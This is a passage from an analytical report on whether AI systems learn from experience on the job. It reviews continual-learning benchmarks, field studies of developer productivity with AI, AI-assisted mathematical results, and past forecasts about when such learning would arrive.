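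The games also do not test Byrnes's claim that fixed weights cannot build new understanding, because solving a game requires only a new combination of ideas that small children already have.

A game's length alone may be less of an obstacle. In MazeBench, a game of exploring and collecting gems, GPT-6 Astra with Schema kept making progress over tens of thousands of actions and matched the median of the top 50 human players. But MazeBench is another game with exact rules, which a program can describe.

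### Ten rounds of a board game

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, built a test with more room for practice. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes how models play a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. It chose the game because few people know it, so a model is unlikely to have memorized good play. The test covers the first five days of a campaign that normally lasts 20 to 25. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours, and mastering the game can take dozens. The agent gets the full rulebook, so the difficulty is in learning to play well. It has to find the 21 scored objectives for itself and learn which cards to put in its deck and how to travel without exhausting its character.

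An agent plays ten times. The first eight playthroughs are for learning, and its score is the better of the last two. The harness compacts the context several times during a single playthrough, usually whenever it reaches 250,000 tokens, so what carries over from one game to the next is a summary and a folder of notes. To separate learning from skill the model had at the start, Epoch AI also gives it a run of only two playthroughs and tells it to score at once:

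learning score = best of the last two out of ten − best of two without practice

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that in July 2026 scores stayed roughly flat however often the models played. Generality Labs, which Epoch AI hired to audit the test, found that agents filled their notes with anecdotes instead of strategy and left contradictions in them. It proposed forcing the agents to reorganize their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because keeping good notes is part of the ability it wants to measure.

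The results then changed quickly. Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one card that let it avoid most of the problems of travel and fatigue. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI has since banned the card because it wants to measure all-round learning, not whether a player spots one trick. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was gaining five objectives from practice in one version of the experiment, and other leading models were gaining two or three. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

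The people in the comparison were 15 acquaintances and professional contacts of the test's creators, two of whom dropped out early. Some had played the game before. Epoch AI paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus bonuses for high scores. They used a text interface much like the agents'. Because the comparison included only 13 people and normally five runs per model, "almost as much" can only be a rough estimate.

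Epoch AI also calculates learning scores differently for people and models. Because people can't forget eight playthroughs, it subtracts the best of their first two games from the best of their last two. The players knew that the first games would not count and may have taken more risks in them, which would make their improvement look larger. Epoch AI saw no sign that anyone had treated those games as throwaways. If the calculation did favour people, the models are even closer to them than Ou's title suggests. On the other hand, it is easier to improve from a low start than from a high one, and some of the people began with experience.

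The harness also affects scores. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when the harness compacted its context early than when it waited until the context was nearly full, while Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with early compaction. Each difference amounts to nearly three of the 21 objectives, as much as most leading models gained from eight games of practice in October.

Even so, EBR-bench is the more direct evidence about learning on the job. The test does not update the models' weights, yet the newest models play better after practice, using only summaries and notes. By the end of the year, better models could write and read the same kind of notes to carry strategy from one game to the next, so the flat scores in July did not show that such notes are inadequate.

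### Building with blocks

Agents did much worse in BuilderBench, where they control a simulated robot arm to build structures out of cubes. In *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach tested some of the strongest models available in March 2026. They looked most closely at an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6, which had three attempts at each structure and kept a written summary of what it had learned. The agents solved many simple tasks, some with as many as nine cubes, but failed the hard ones.

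One of the hard structures is a T made of three cubes, with two resting side by side on the third. Each cube is 4 centimetres wide, so the centre of each upper cube is 2 centimetres from the middle of the base, directly above its edge. The slightest nudge tips it off. The solution is to turn the base by 45 degrees, because a cube reaches further along its diagonal:

4/2 = 2.0 cm from the middle, but 4/√2 ≈ 2.8 cm when turned

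In its summary, the agent correctly recorded that the overlap was too small but proposed that the two upper cubes might steady each other. It never tried turning the base.

In another task, the agent had to position two cubes in mid-air, one above the other. It could have done this by gripping both at once. After its first attempt, it wrote that there was probably an invisible base under the target, although the cubes had come to rest on the ground.

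A fuller record would not have helped much in either case, since the agent had the relevant facts and drew the wrong conclusion or tried nothing new. Ghugare and colleagues think the main problem was a lack of exploration. The agents nearly always chose whatever action seemed likely to finish the task immediately, and hardly ever did something just to see what would happen, as saxophone students often do. This lack of exploration is a different shortcoming from the loss of information in notes. It also isn't obviously due to fixed weights, because an agent can decide to experiment without changing them.

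The comparison with people is informal here because Ghugare and colleagues did not report a human baseline. The agent also had only three attempts, which is few for a task that depends on playing around, and it received the cubes' positions as lists of coordinates, which may have made it harder to notice things that a person would see at a glance. Most importantly, the models are old. In the month of these tests, Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which also requires a player to experiment, and by November several models were scoring above 97 percent. Scores on BuilderBench might have risen similarly. Ghugare and colleagues expect that systems may eventually pass it by memorizing enough building tricks, and they plan to add structures that those tricks do not cover.

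## Tests on sequences of professional tasks

Most jobs don't have the exact rules of a game, and the work changes from day to day. In 2026 several research groups built tests from sequences of professional tasks, such as fixing one bug after another in the same program, to see whether agents improve as they go.

An ordinary benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, cannot show whether a model learns during the test. If one model answers 60 of 100 database questions correctly and its successor answers 80, the successor may simply have known more about databases when it started. Scores that rise during a test don't prove learning either, since the later questions may be easier.

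Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tried to measure learning separately from ability. Their test has six tasks: fixing bugs in two open-source programs, mapping the occupied channels in a radio band, estimating survival rates for an imaginary disease, querying a database, playing poker against opponents with fixed habits, and forecasting furniture sales. Each task is a series of problems that share a hidden pattern, which an agent can discover by working on them but could not have learned in training.

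### Measuring what memory adds

In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews. Nobody tells it how the database is organized, and the designers have disguised the column names and planted inconsistencies. The column for verified purchases is called "vrf", for example, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent can explore with up to 15 queries per question. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a correct one earns

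r = 1 − (queries used / 15)

One question is how many electronics purchases are verified. An agent with no information about the database needs two or three queries to find the right table and column, while one that remembers them from earlier questions needs a single query and receives a reward of 0.93.

After question 20, the database's electronics table gets a new column of updated prices. The old column remains, so an agent that relies on what it learned earlier gets a plausible but outdated price and no error message.

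To measure learning, Asawa and colleagues ran each system in two ways, once with its memory carried from problem to problem and once with its memory wiped after every problem. The second score is the stateless baseline. The gain on problem t is

gₜ = rₜ(with memory) − rₜ(stateless)

Whatever makes a problem easy or hard for that system affects both scores, so it cancels out. But a system with a baseline of 0.9 cannot gain more than 0.1, which makes gains hard to compare. The normalised gain therefore divides by the room for improvement:

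normalised gain = (average with memory − average stateless) / (maximum − average stateless)

Here are three systems with invented scores, where the maximum is 1:

| System | Stateless | With memory | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 10% |
| Weak | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 40% |
| Nearly perfect | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 50% |

The weak system learned much more than the strong one, but an employer should prefer the strong one because it does the job better. The nearly perfect system has the highest normalised gain although it improved by only 0.03, so the measure can overstate how much systems close to the maximum have learned. Asawa and colleagues also rank systems by how well they do with memory, using the same reference score for all.

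### A full record and a notepad

The best system by both measures was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full record of its work in the context. Its normalised gain was 25.4 percent. The same model with a notepad, which it updated at every turn, gained 18.2 percent. Dividing the reported gain on each task by the room for improvement shows where the difference comes from:

| Task | Problems | Full record | Notepad |
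|---|---|---|---|
| Radio channels | 90 | 24% | 23% |
| Bug fixing | 19 | 23% | 8% |
| Survival rates | 20 | 7% | 16% |
| Database | 40 | 25% | 11% |
| Poker | 120 | 3% | −25% |
| Furniture sales | 12 | 71% | 75% |
| Average | | 25.4% | 18.2% |

More than half of the difference comes from poker. Without it, the two averages would be 30 and 27 percent. With its memory wiped after each hand, Sonnet won about 317 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) over 120 hands. It won 340 with the full record but only 115 with the notepad. If the notes had only left things out, Sonnet should have done no worse than with no memory, so they must have misled it.

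The furniture-sales task accounts for almost half of the winner's average gain. Each year the agent receives only the past year's figures for one store, because the simulated company deletes older ones. But the agent keeps its folder from year to year, so it can save the old figures, its code and any statistical model it has fitted to them. Much of the gain on this task may come from having more data rather than from lessons the agent has learned.

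Sonnet's result on the survival task is a real example of a weak system with a high gain. Sonnet improved more with the notepad than with the full record, but its total score with the notepad was still below zero. An agent that reported the study's overall average for every group of patients would have scored zero.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full record works better than dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for Sonnet's notepad, but less clearly elsewhere. With GPT-5.4, the full record gained 20.1 percent and Mem0, which automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, gained 20.2 percent. In Claude Code, which compacts long conversations, Sonnet gained 23.9 percent on average, nearly as much as with the full record, and 43.6 percent on the database task. But ACE, which updates a playbook after each problem, gained only 8.6 percent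 with GPT-5.4 and cost about $63 per run, more than three times as much as the full record.

The full record also had favourable conditions, because the sequences are short enough for it to be practical.

The baseline is a weak point in these comparisons because Asawa and colleagues ran nearly every system five times with memory but only once without it. On the survival task, GPT-5.4's stateless total ranged from 0.38 to 1.38 across the memory systems, although none of them could carry anything over in those runs. Differences between the harnesses may explain some of this variation. But the maximum total is only about 3.2, so a baseline run that scored low by chance could easily make a loss look like a gain.

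### Keeping old lessons and taking in new ones

A system could gain by remembering old lessons or by adjusting quickly to new conditions. To tell these apart, Asawa and colleagues divided each task into stages, such as the database before and after the change. They call the gain on the first problem of each stage stability, because only lessons from earlier stages can help there. The gain on the remaining problems is plasticity, since by then the agent has some experience of the new stage. With each part weighted by its share of the problems,

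normalised gain = stability + plasticity

Sonnet with its notepad had the most stable learning, but it adapted less well to new information than the full record and Claude Code did. GPT-5.4 with the full record had almost no stability, so it improved mainly through repeated exposure to the current stage, and its performance fell when the stage changed.

The measure of stability is based on very few problems. The database task has only two stages, and the agent starts the first with no memory, so the estimate in each run depends on how the agent handles question 21.

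In individual runs, agents often formed a false belief early and kept it even after feedback that their answers were wrong. In other cases, they gave up a sound belief too easily. One agent decided that it had overestimated sales of a king-size bed in New York, so it forecast almost no growth for the next five years. When its overall score, which covered 75 forecasts, slipped from 0.945 to 0.936, the agent concluded that it had underestimated the bed's sales and forecast growth of about 16 percent a year.

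In the survival task, one agent had notes from earlier studies about variables such as family history and education, which the fifteenth study did not measure. The agent concluded that 28 of the 36 patient groups came from "a different study schema" and gave the same three survival rates for all of them. A longer context would not have helped, because the agent already had the relevant information but did not recognize that it applied.

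### Results from newer models

All the models in these results are out of date. In late November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page listed only the 12 systems from the launch. It had no result for Claude Fable 5 or any later model, although the same page showed Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra near the top of other tests. Some of the leaderboard's figures differ from the paper's. On the leaderboard, Sonnet with the full record and Sonnet in Claude Code tie at 24.1 percent, and GPT-5.4 with a notepad has a gain of 15.6 percent, twice the paper's figure.

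Newer models might do much better. In Epoch AI's board game, some models hardly improved with practice in July, but by the autumn their successors did improve.

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, tested some newer models on machine-learning research. In each task the agent gets a dataset and, usually, 30 minutes to build a program that makes accurate predictions from it. There are nine families of tasks, each with three to five tasks that call for similar methods. Each agent did the tasks once in a continuous session that kept its files, and once with a fresh start for every task.

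To measure efficiency, Qin and colleagues averaged the agent's best score so far over the whole time allowed, counting zero until it submitted a working solution. Suppose two agents both finish with 80 points, but one submits its solution after 3 minutes and the other after 12. Their averages are

80 × 27/30 = 72 and 80 × 18/30 = 48

Memory helped all five agents by this measure. The gain was 3.0 points for GPT-5.4, 6.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 7.5 for Claude Opus 5, 20.9 for Sonnet 4.6 and 21.3 for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 also submitted its first working solution 9.2 minutes sooner with memory than without it.

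Memory hardly changed the final results. A quarter of the way through the allotted time, agents with memory led by an average of 24 points, but by the deadline the average lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still scored higher with memory. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol finished slightly lower on average with memory than without it. Both scored about 80 out of 100 when they started fresh, so half an hour was apparently enough for them to relearn what they had forgotten. An employer would still value getting the same result sooner. Over a longer job, the saved time might also improve the results, but the tasks were too short to test that.

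Qin and colleagues also gave agents lessons from relevant tasks, lessons from the wrong tasks, or no lessons. The relevant lessons changed what the agents tried first and where they searched, but did not consistently improve the final result. Most of these comparisons each rest on a single pair of runs.

### Five assignments in one job

*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, covers a wider range of work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks for 89 roles in fields such as finance, law, healthcare and engineering. Each task has five assignments, or levels, and the agent has to pass each one to reach the next.

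In one task, the agent works for a team whose chip contains an old version of an open-source processor. It first finds out which later bug fixes affect the chip. It then must explain errors in one of the processor's counters, add the fixes to the old version, prepare the patched design for a security review, and write a notice for customers who have already bought chips. The later assignments use the list of fixes from the first, so a careless list will cause problems in several of them.

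An agent passes a level only if another model, acting as grader, accepts every item on the level's checklist, which has about 27 items on average. The grader agreed with human judges on 96.9 percent of individual items, but a single mistaken rejection fails the level. When an agent fails a level, the task ends and the remaining levels count as failures.

In one run, each agent could revise its work once after a failure and was told which category of the checklist it had failed. The best of the 17 systems, Claude Code with Opus 5, cleared 47.7 percent of the 600 levels and completed 28 of the 120 tasks. In a separate run with one submission per level and no feedback, the same system cleared 42.2 percent of the levels. The median difference between the two runs across all 17 systems was 5.3 percentage points.

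These scores don't separate learning from ability. Every system kept its memory throughout, so there is no stateless baseline. The rule that a failure ends the task also makes performance seem to fall off steeply. Opus 5 cleared the first level in 86 percent of tasks and the fifth in only 23 percent, but among the later levels it actually reached, it passed between 66 and 85 percent at each stage. An imaginary system that learned nothing and had a 75 percent chance of passing any level would clear, on average,

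0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + 0.75⁴ + 0.75⁵ ≈ 2.3 levels out of 5

That is 46 percent of all levels, and the system would complete 24 percent of tasks, almost the same as Opus 5. Opus 5 may well have learned a lot, since later levels have longer checklists and depend on earlier work, but its score would be about the same if it had not.

The 5.3 points don't measure learning either, because even a system that ignored the feedback would sometimes pass on a second attempt by luck. The two runs were also separate, so chance affects the difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro, running in a harness called OpenClaw, cleared fewer levels with two attempts (10.0 percent) than with one (11.3 percent). The harness mattered more than the additional attempt. With feedback, the same six models cleared an average of 16.8 percent of levels in OpenClaw and 28.2 percent in another harness, Hermes-Agent.

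*Continual Learning Exam* describes how to isolate the knowledge a system carries between tasks by repeating the test with the harness reset before each task. To measure what an agent learns within one job, researchers would also have to reset the harness before each level. Even then, the files and records from the agent's earlier assignments would remain, and a capable newcomer could reconstruct a lot from them.

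### When earlier work helps

A memory system can also fail to help because the tasks have too little in common. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested this by controlling which tasks came before others. In their "compositional" sequences, a later task can reuse something from an earlier one, such as part of a program, a piece of evidence or a way of working. The "naive" sequences are not arranged to allow such reuse. The tasks cover coding, research and language understanding.

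Wizwand's page of published scores, *Code Generation on CodeEval-Pro BigCodeBench-Lite-Pro and HumanEval-Pro (1st Pass)*, lists the coding results. An agent without memory got 44.8 percent right. In the naive sequences, the seven memory methods all scored lower, from 35.4 to 44.5 percent. In the compositional sequences, they scored from 39.6 to 66.7 percent. ExpRAG went from five points below the agent without memory in the naive sequences to 18 points above it in the compositional ones. The best score came from Shu and colleagues' own method, MemProbe, which filters out unreliable experiences before storing them.

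A test of memory on unrelated tasks can therefore make a good method look useless, and this may have happened at the simulated bank. But three of the seven methods did no better than the agent without memory even when there was something to reuse. Shu and colleagues also found that memory often helped little on tasks held back for later testing, and sometimes made performance worse.

Real jobs probably fall somewhere between the two kinds of sequence. A claims handler sees many similar cases but has to notice what they have in common, because nobody arranges for one claim to contain part of the answer to the next.

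### The missing human scores

None of these tests has yet produced a comparison between people and AI systems.

| Test | Length of a sequence | Scores for people | Systems that change their weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Continual Learning Bench* | 12 to 120 problems | None yet | None |
| *Continual AutoResearch* | 3 to 5 tasks, usually 30 minutes each | None | None |
| *Continual Learning Exam* | 120 tasks of up to 5 levels | None | None |
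| *AGENTCL* | Two passes through a set of tasks | None listed | None |

Two or three experts checked each task in *Continual Learning Bench* and judged that a person could learn from it, but they did not take the test. Snorkel AI says work has begun on human scores for some of the tasks.

Without such scores, a gain of 25.4 percent could be far below what people would achieve or fairly close to it. The maximum score is not a useful comparison, because no learner could reach it. In the database task, it requires answering every question correctly without a single query, including the first, when nobody could know anything about the database. In the bug-fixing task, it requires solving every problem in one step.

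People also have no stateless baseline, because researchers can't wipe an analyst's memory after each question. For the database task, researchers could instead have 40 analysts who had never seen the database answer one question each. Their average would be the baseline for other analysts who answered all 40. The same formula would then give a human gain to compare with the model's.

Even that comparison would cover only a short period of work. Patel's claim is about what an employee learns over six months. A person who is no better than an agent after 40 questions might be far ahead after 4,000. *Continual Learning Exam* has a longer sequence, but it switches to a different role after at most five levels, so it is more like a long series of temporary jobs than six months in the same job.

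Another gap is that none of the systems tested change their weights. A developer could fine-tune a model on the first 20 database questions and test whether it answers the next 20 with fewer queries than a model that keeps the full record. The fine-tuned model might be more fluent at applying what it learned, but it might also be more likely to keep using the old price column.

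## Evidence from real use and from past forecasts

People have worked with AI systems for far longer than any of these tests lasts. Most of the detailed records of this work come from programming, because software logs nearly everything developers do.

### Experienced developers on their own projects

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known trial in early 2025. As Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. Each developer described a task, and then a random draw decided whether they could use AI for it, which usually meant the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The effect of AI is

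S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

After adjusting for difficulty, tasks took the developers 19 percent longer with AI than without it. They had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, including unwritten knowledge of the project. One developer said the AI often acted like a new contributor and made edits in the wrong place. Another knew that a certain line had to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility, and found it very hard to give the model that kind of context.

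Patel would expect this, but the evidence is weak because it comes from interviews, and the trial did not vary how much the model knew about a project. The AI was also unreliable in general, and developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. The developer could explain the compatibility problem to an interviewer, so a comment next to the line might have been enough for the model. The harder problem may be that someone who has made 1,500 changes to a project knows thousands of such facts and has never had a reason to list them.

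METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI now saved the original group 18 percent of their time and the new group 4 percent, though both margins of error included zero. The true savings are probably larger, because between 30 and 50 percent of the developers kept some tasks out of the trial that they did not want to do without AI.

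If the slowdown did become a time saving, unwritten knowledge was not a fixed obstacle. A stronger model can work out more of it by reading the code. But the projects are public, so newer models may also have trained on them.

People's own estimates of their gains are less reliable. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates time savings of 1.5 to 13 times for seven METR staff on the tasks they did with Claude Code, and treats those figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain.

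### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Their average rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month.

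He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI. They split the gain into a jump at the start, a part that grew with accumulated use, and a small remainder linked to the date of the order. On a logarithmic scale,

0.14 + 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.54, and e^0.54 ≈ 1.72

By this estimate, AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.7. A stricter estimate, which also controls for company-wide changes each month, gives 1.46. In both, most of the gain came with accumulated use. In the first, each doubling of a developer's accumulated AI-written code was associated with about 3 percent more pull requests.

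Something improved with experience at this company, but we can't tell from the data what it was, and it could have happened without the AI itself learning anything about the company. The developers may have learned which jobs to give the AI and how to describe them. The models also improved, since Anthropic released three new ones during the study. The researchers tried to measure the effect of each release, but an imaginary release in a month without one appeared to have just as large an effect. Developers who were productive for other reasons would also have accumulated more AI-written code.

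The age of the code is a better clue about workplace knowledge. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code collections created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, where the effect could have been due to chance. Old code tends to depend on decisions that nobody recorded, so the difference fits what METR's developers said. But the newer collections also use more modern technology, which the models may handle better for other reasons.

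The company may also be producing less material that an agent could learn from. A colleague's comment explaining what is wrong with a change is the kind of written correction that helped the agent at the simulated bank. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from 19 to 84 percent. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not increase, so there was no sudden drop in quality.

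### From code to finished software

AI tools have increased coding activity more than they have increased software releases. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Coding activity rose by a total of 40 percent with the first generation of AI tools, 140 percent by the second and 180 percent by the third. According to MIT Sloan, the same developers started 50 percent more projects and made 30 percent more releases. Demirer and colleagues also found somewhat more new apps in four large app stores, but no increase in total app use.

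They attribute the difference to the human work that remains. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, of which 40 go into writing code. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, the 40 hours shrink to about 14 and the release takes 74:

100 / 74 ≈ 1.35

The result is 35 percent more releases, close to what the researchers measured, although the split between 40 and 60 hours is invented.

Some of those other 60 hours go into work that requires knowing the users, the company and the history of the product, and an agent that learned on the job could do more of this work. Others go into waiting for approval or talking to customers, which learning would not eliminate. The study does not separate the two, so we can't tell from its result how many of the hours are due to a lack of learning.

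### Paid projects and professional tasks

The Remote Labor Index (Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI can complete real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The AI passes if human evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The best agent passed on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, while the newsletter Import AI (2026) reports 16.1 percent as the best result in July. Part of the increase comes from a better harness, in which a second agent criticizes the work before it goes to the evaluators.

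In OpenAI's GDPval, professionals compare AI and human work on tasks from 44 occupations without knowing which is which. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2's work matched or beat the human work in about 71 percent of comparisons. The same model had a pass rate of 2.5 percent on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Since the model was the same, the gap must come from the tests. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, while many of the freelance projects need 3D models, video or sound.

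Neither test measures learning on the job. Each project comes with a description and the files it needs, and the AI never works for the same client for months. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that even high scores on such tests would not mean that AI could take over whole professions. Likewise, the low scores on the Remote Labor Index do not show that AI cannot learn. When GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom, for example, it submitted an attractive picture from an image generator along with a malformed 3D model, a failure that knowing the client better would not have fixed.

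Epoch AI tested AI models on its own staff's work, which comes closer to testing knowledge of a workplace because the AI has to gather the context for itself. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met about 65 percent of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5 percent on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, on tasks from banking, law and consulting that take people several hours.

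Patel (2026) says in the notes to *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* that his podcast now uses an agent called Grok Bot for part of its editing. When an editor posts a rough cut, the agent reads the transcript, suggests edits using a file of Patel's preferences, and proposes clips. This account is an advertisement for a sponsor, so it is poor evidence of how good the suggestions are. But it describes an agent using notes to do some of the work that Patel had used as his example, while human editors still make the cuts and Patel reviews the results.

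### Proofs that nobody had found

Research results are the strongest support for the performance standard. In November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was proved with AI. Generations of mathematicians had failed to prove it, and hardly any employer asks for work at this level.

A month earlier, AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held belief about a standard computer science problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, and the best algorithms before 2026 took about 1.31ⁿ. The hypothesis held that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* presented an algorithm whose exponent,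 divided by n, shrinks toward zero as n grows. An internal Claude model had found the core of the algorithm on October 16 with no human input. OpenAI released its own refutation ten days later, with a computer-checked proof.

These results are evidence against the impression Byrnes cited, that models fall back on familiar ideas when the work is very new. Models train on many papers that assume the exponential time hypothesis, yet a model found an algorithm that contradicts it. But those papers present it as a hypothesis, so the model did not have to unlearn something its training had presented as fact.

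It is harder to say whether the model built new understanding during the run. A company can let a model reason and keep notes while its weights stay fixed, or it can train the model between attempts. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved olympiad problems in 2024, trained itself on variations of a hard problem while still working on it. We can't tell from a finished proof which method was used. If Claude's weights stayed fixed, then reasoning and notes were enough for a discovery that human experts had missed for decades.

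Even that would not refute Byrnes, because a new algorithm can combine familiar ideas in a way nobody had tried. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so experts could follow the ideas quickly. In Byrnes's sealed data centre, models would have to keep building on their own discoveries for a century. Researchers could now test a small part of his claim by giving the new 3-SAT papers to a model that finished training before October 2026, asking it for results that go beyond them, and comparing it with the same model after further training on the papers.

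### Learning through the next version

A developer can also add discoveries and corrections to the weights later by training the next version of the model on them. This is also learning from experience, although the developer chooses what to keep and the earlier version never benefits.

Cursor has documented one case in detail. Its Tab feature suggests code as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores each suggestion. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), the company describes collecting these reactions, training on them and releasing a new version, with one to two hours between releasing a version and having enough data for the next step. In its example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and making no suggestion earns nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for a suggestion is

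0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. Cursor reported that the resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them 28 percent more often.

This shows that use can improve a model within hours or days. But the training pools the reactions of all users, so the model learns what programmers in general accept, not why one company keeps an odd line of code. And the reward measures whether programmers accept the code, which is not quite the same as whether the code is good.

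Some start-ups want to train a separate model for each customer. Applied Compute, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2025, trains models on a company's data and ways of working. Investors are betting on what such models could do, but their funding isn't evidence that training teaches a model about a workplace better than giving it notes would.

### The record of forecasts

Several people in this dispute have given dates.

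| Forecaster | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | Even odds that AI can do a small business's taxes from start to finish | 2028 |
| Patel | Even odds that AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | 2032 |
| Sutskever | A system that learns as well as people do | 2030 to 2045 |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic | Continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" | 2026 |

Only Douglas's forecast is due, with less than four weeks of the year left, and whether it came true depends on what counts as "satisfying". Models did begin to improve with practice in 2026, as Epoch AI's board game showed. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, set a much higher standard in his interview with Transformer. He wants a system that collects its own training data from arbitrary new experiences, works out for itself what problem it is trying to solve, and adds what it learns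 without overwriting old memories. Neither an agent that writes better notes about a board game nor Cursor's training, in which engineers chose the problem and the reward, meets that standard. On the evidence so far, Douglas correctly predicted progress but was probably wrong that it would settle the matter.

Patel's forecast from December 2025 looks better. He expected that within a year companies would have something they would call continual learning, and that human-level learning on the job would take another five to ten years. The first prediction has roughly come true, though it was the easier one to get right.

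In September 2026, Patel asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason why superintelligent AI might not have transformed the world by 2036. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra described a scenario in which models excel at everything people put into a benchmark or training environment but do not carry those skills over to real work, and continual learning remains unsolved. He considered this unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some transfer to real work. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, expected models to remain held back by their weakest abilities, such as judgment and checking their own work. He described a cycle in which people take each new model for AGI and find it dumb after about a month. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, which runs AI models for other companies, said the answer depends on how far today's methods are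 from the best learner that could run on a chip.

Schulman also said that a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive, which fits what Demirer and colleagues measured. In his account, unlike Patel's, poor judgment can hold a system back even if it learns well, and a month of disappointment may only mean that users have found weaknesses that were there from the start.

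Forecasts about AI in general have mostly been too cautious. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. Expert forecasters with strong track records expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the companies passed that by July. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, and they reached 94 percent by September. Company leaders, however, were slightly too optimistic.

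If learning on the job follows the same pattern, Patel's and Sutskever's dates are too late. But models can raise a benchmark score or a company's revenue by knowing more when they are released, without learning anything afterwards. Testing Patel's 2032 forecast would require comparing a person and an AI after six months in the same job. Without such a comparison, people could still disagree in 2032 about whether he was right.
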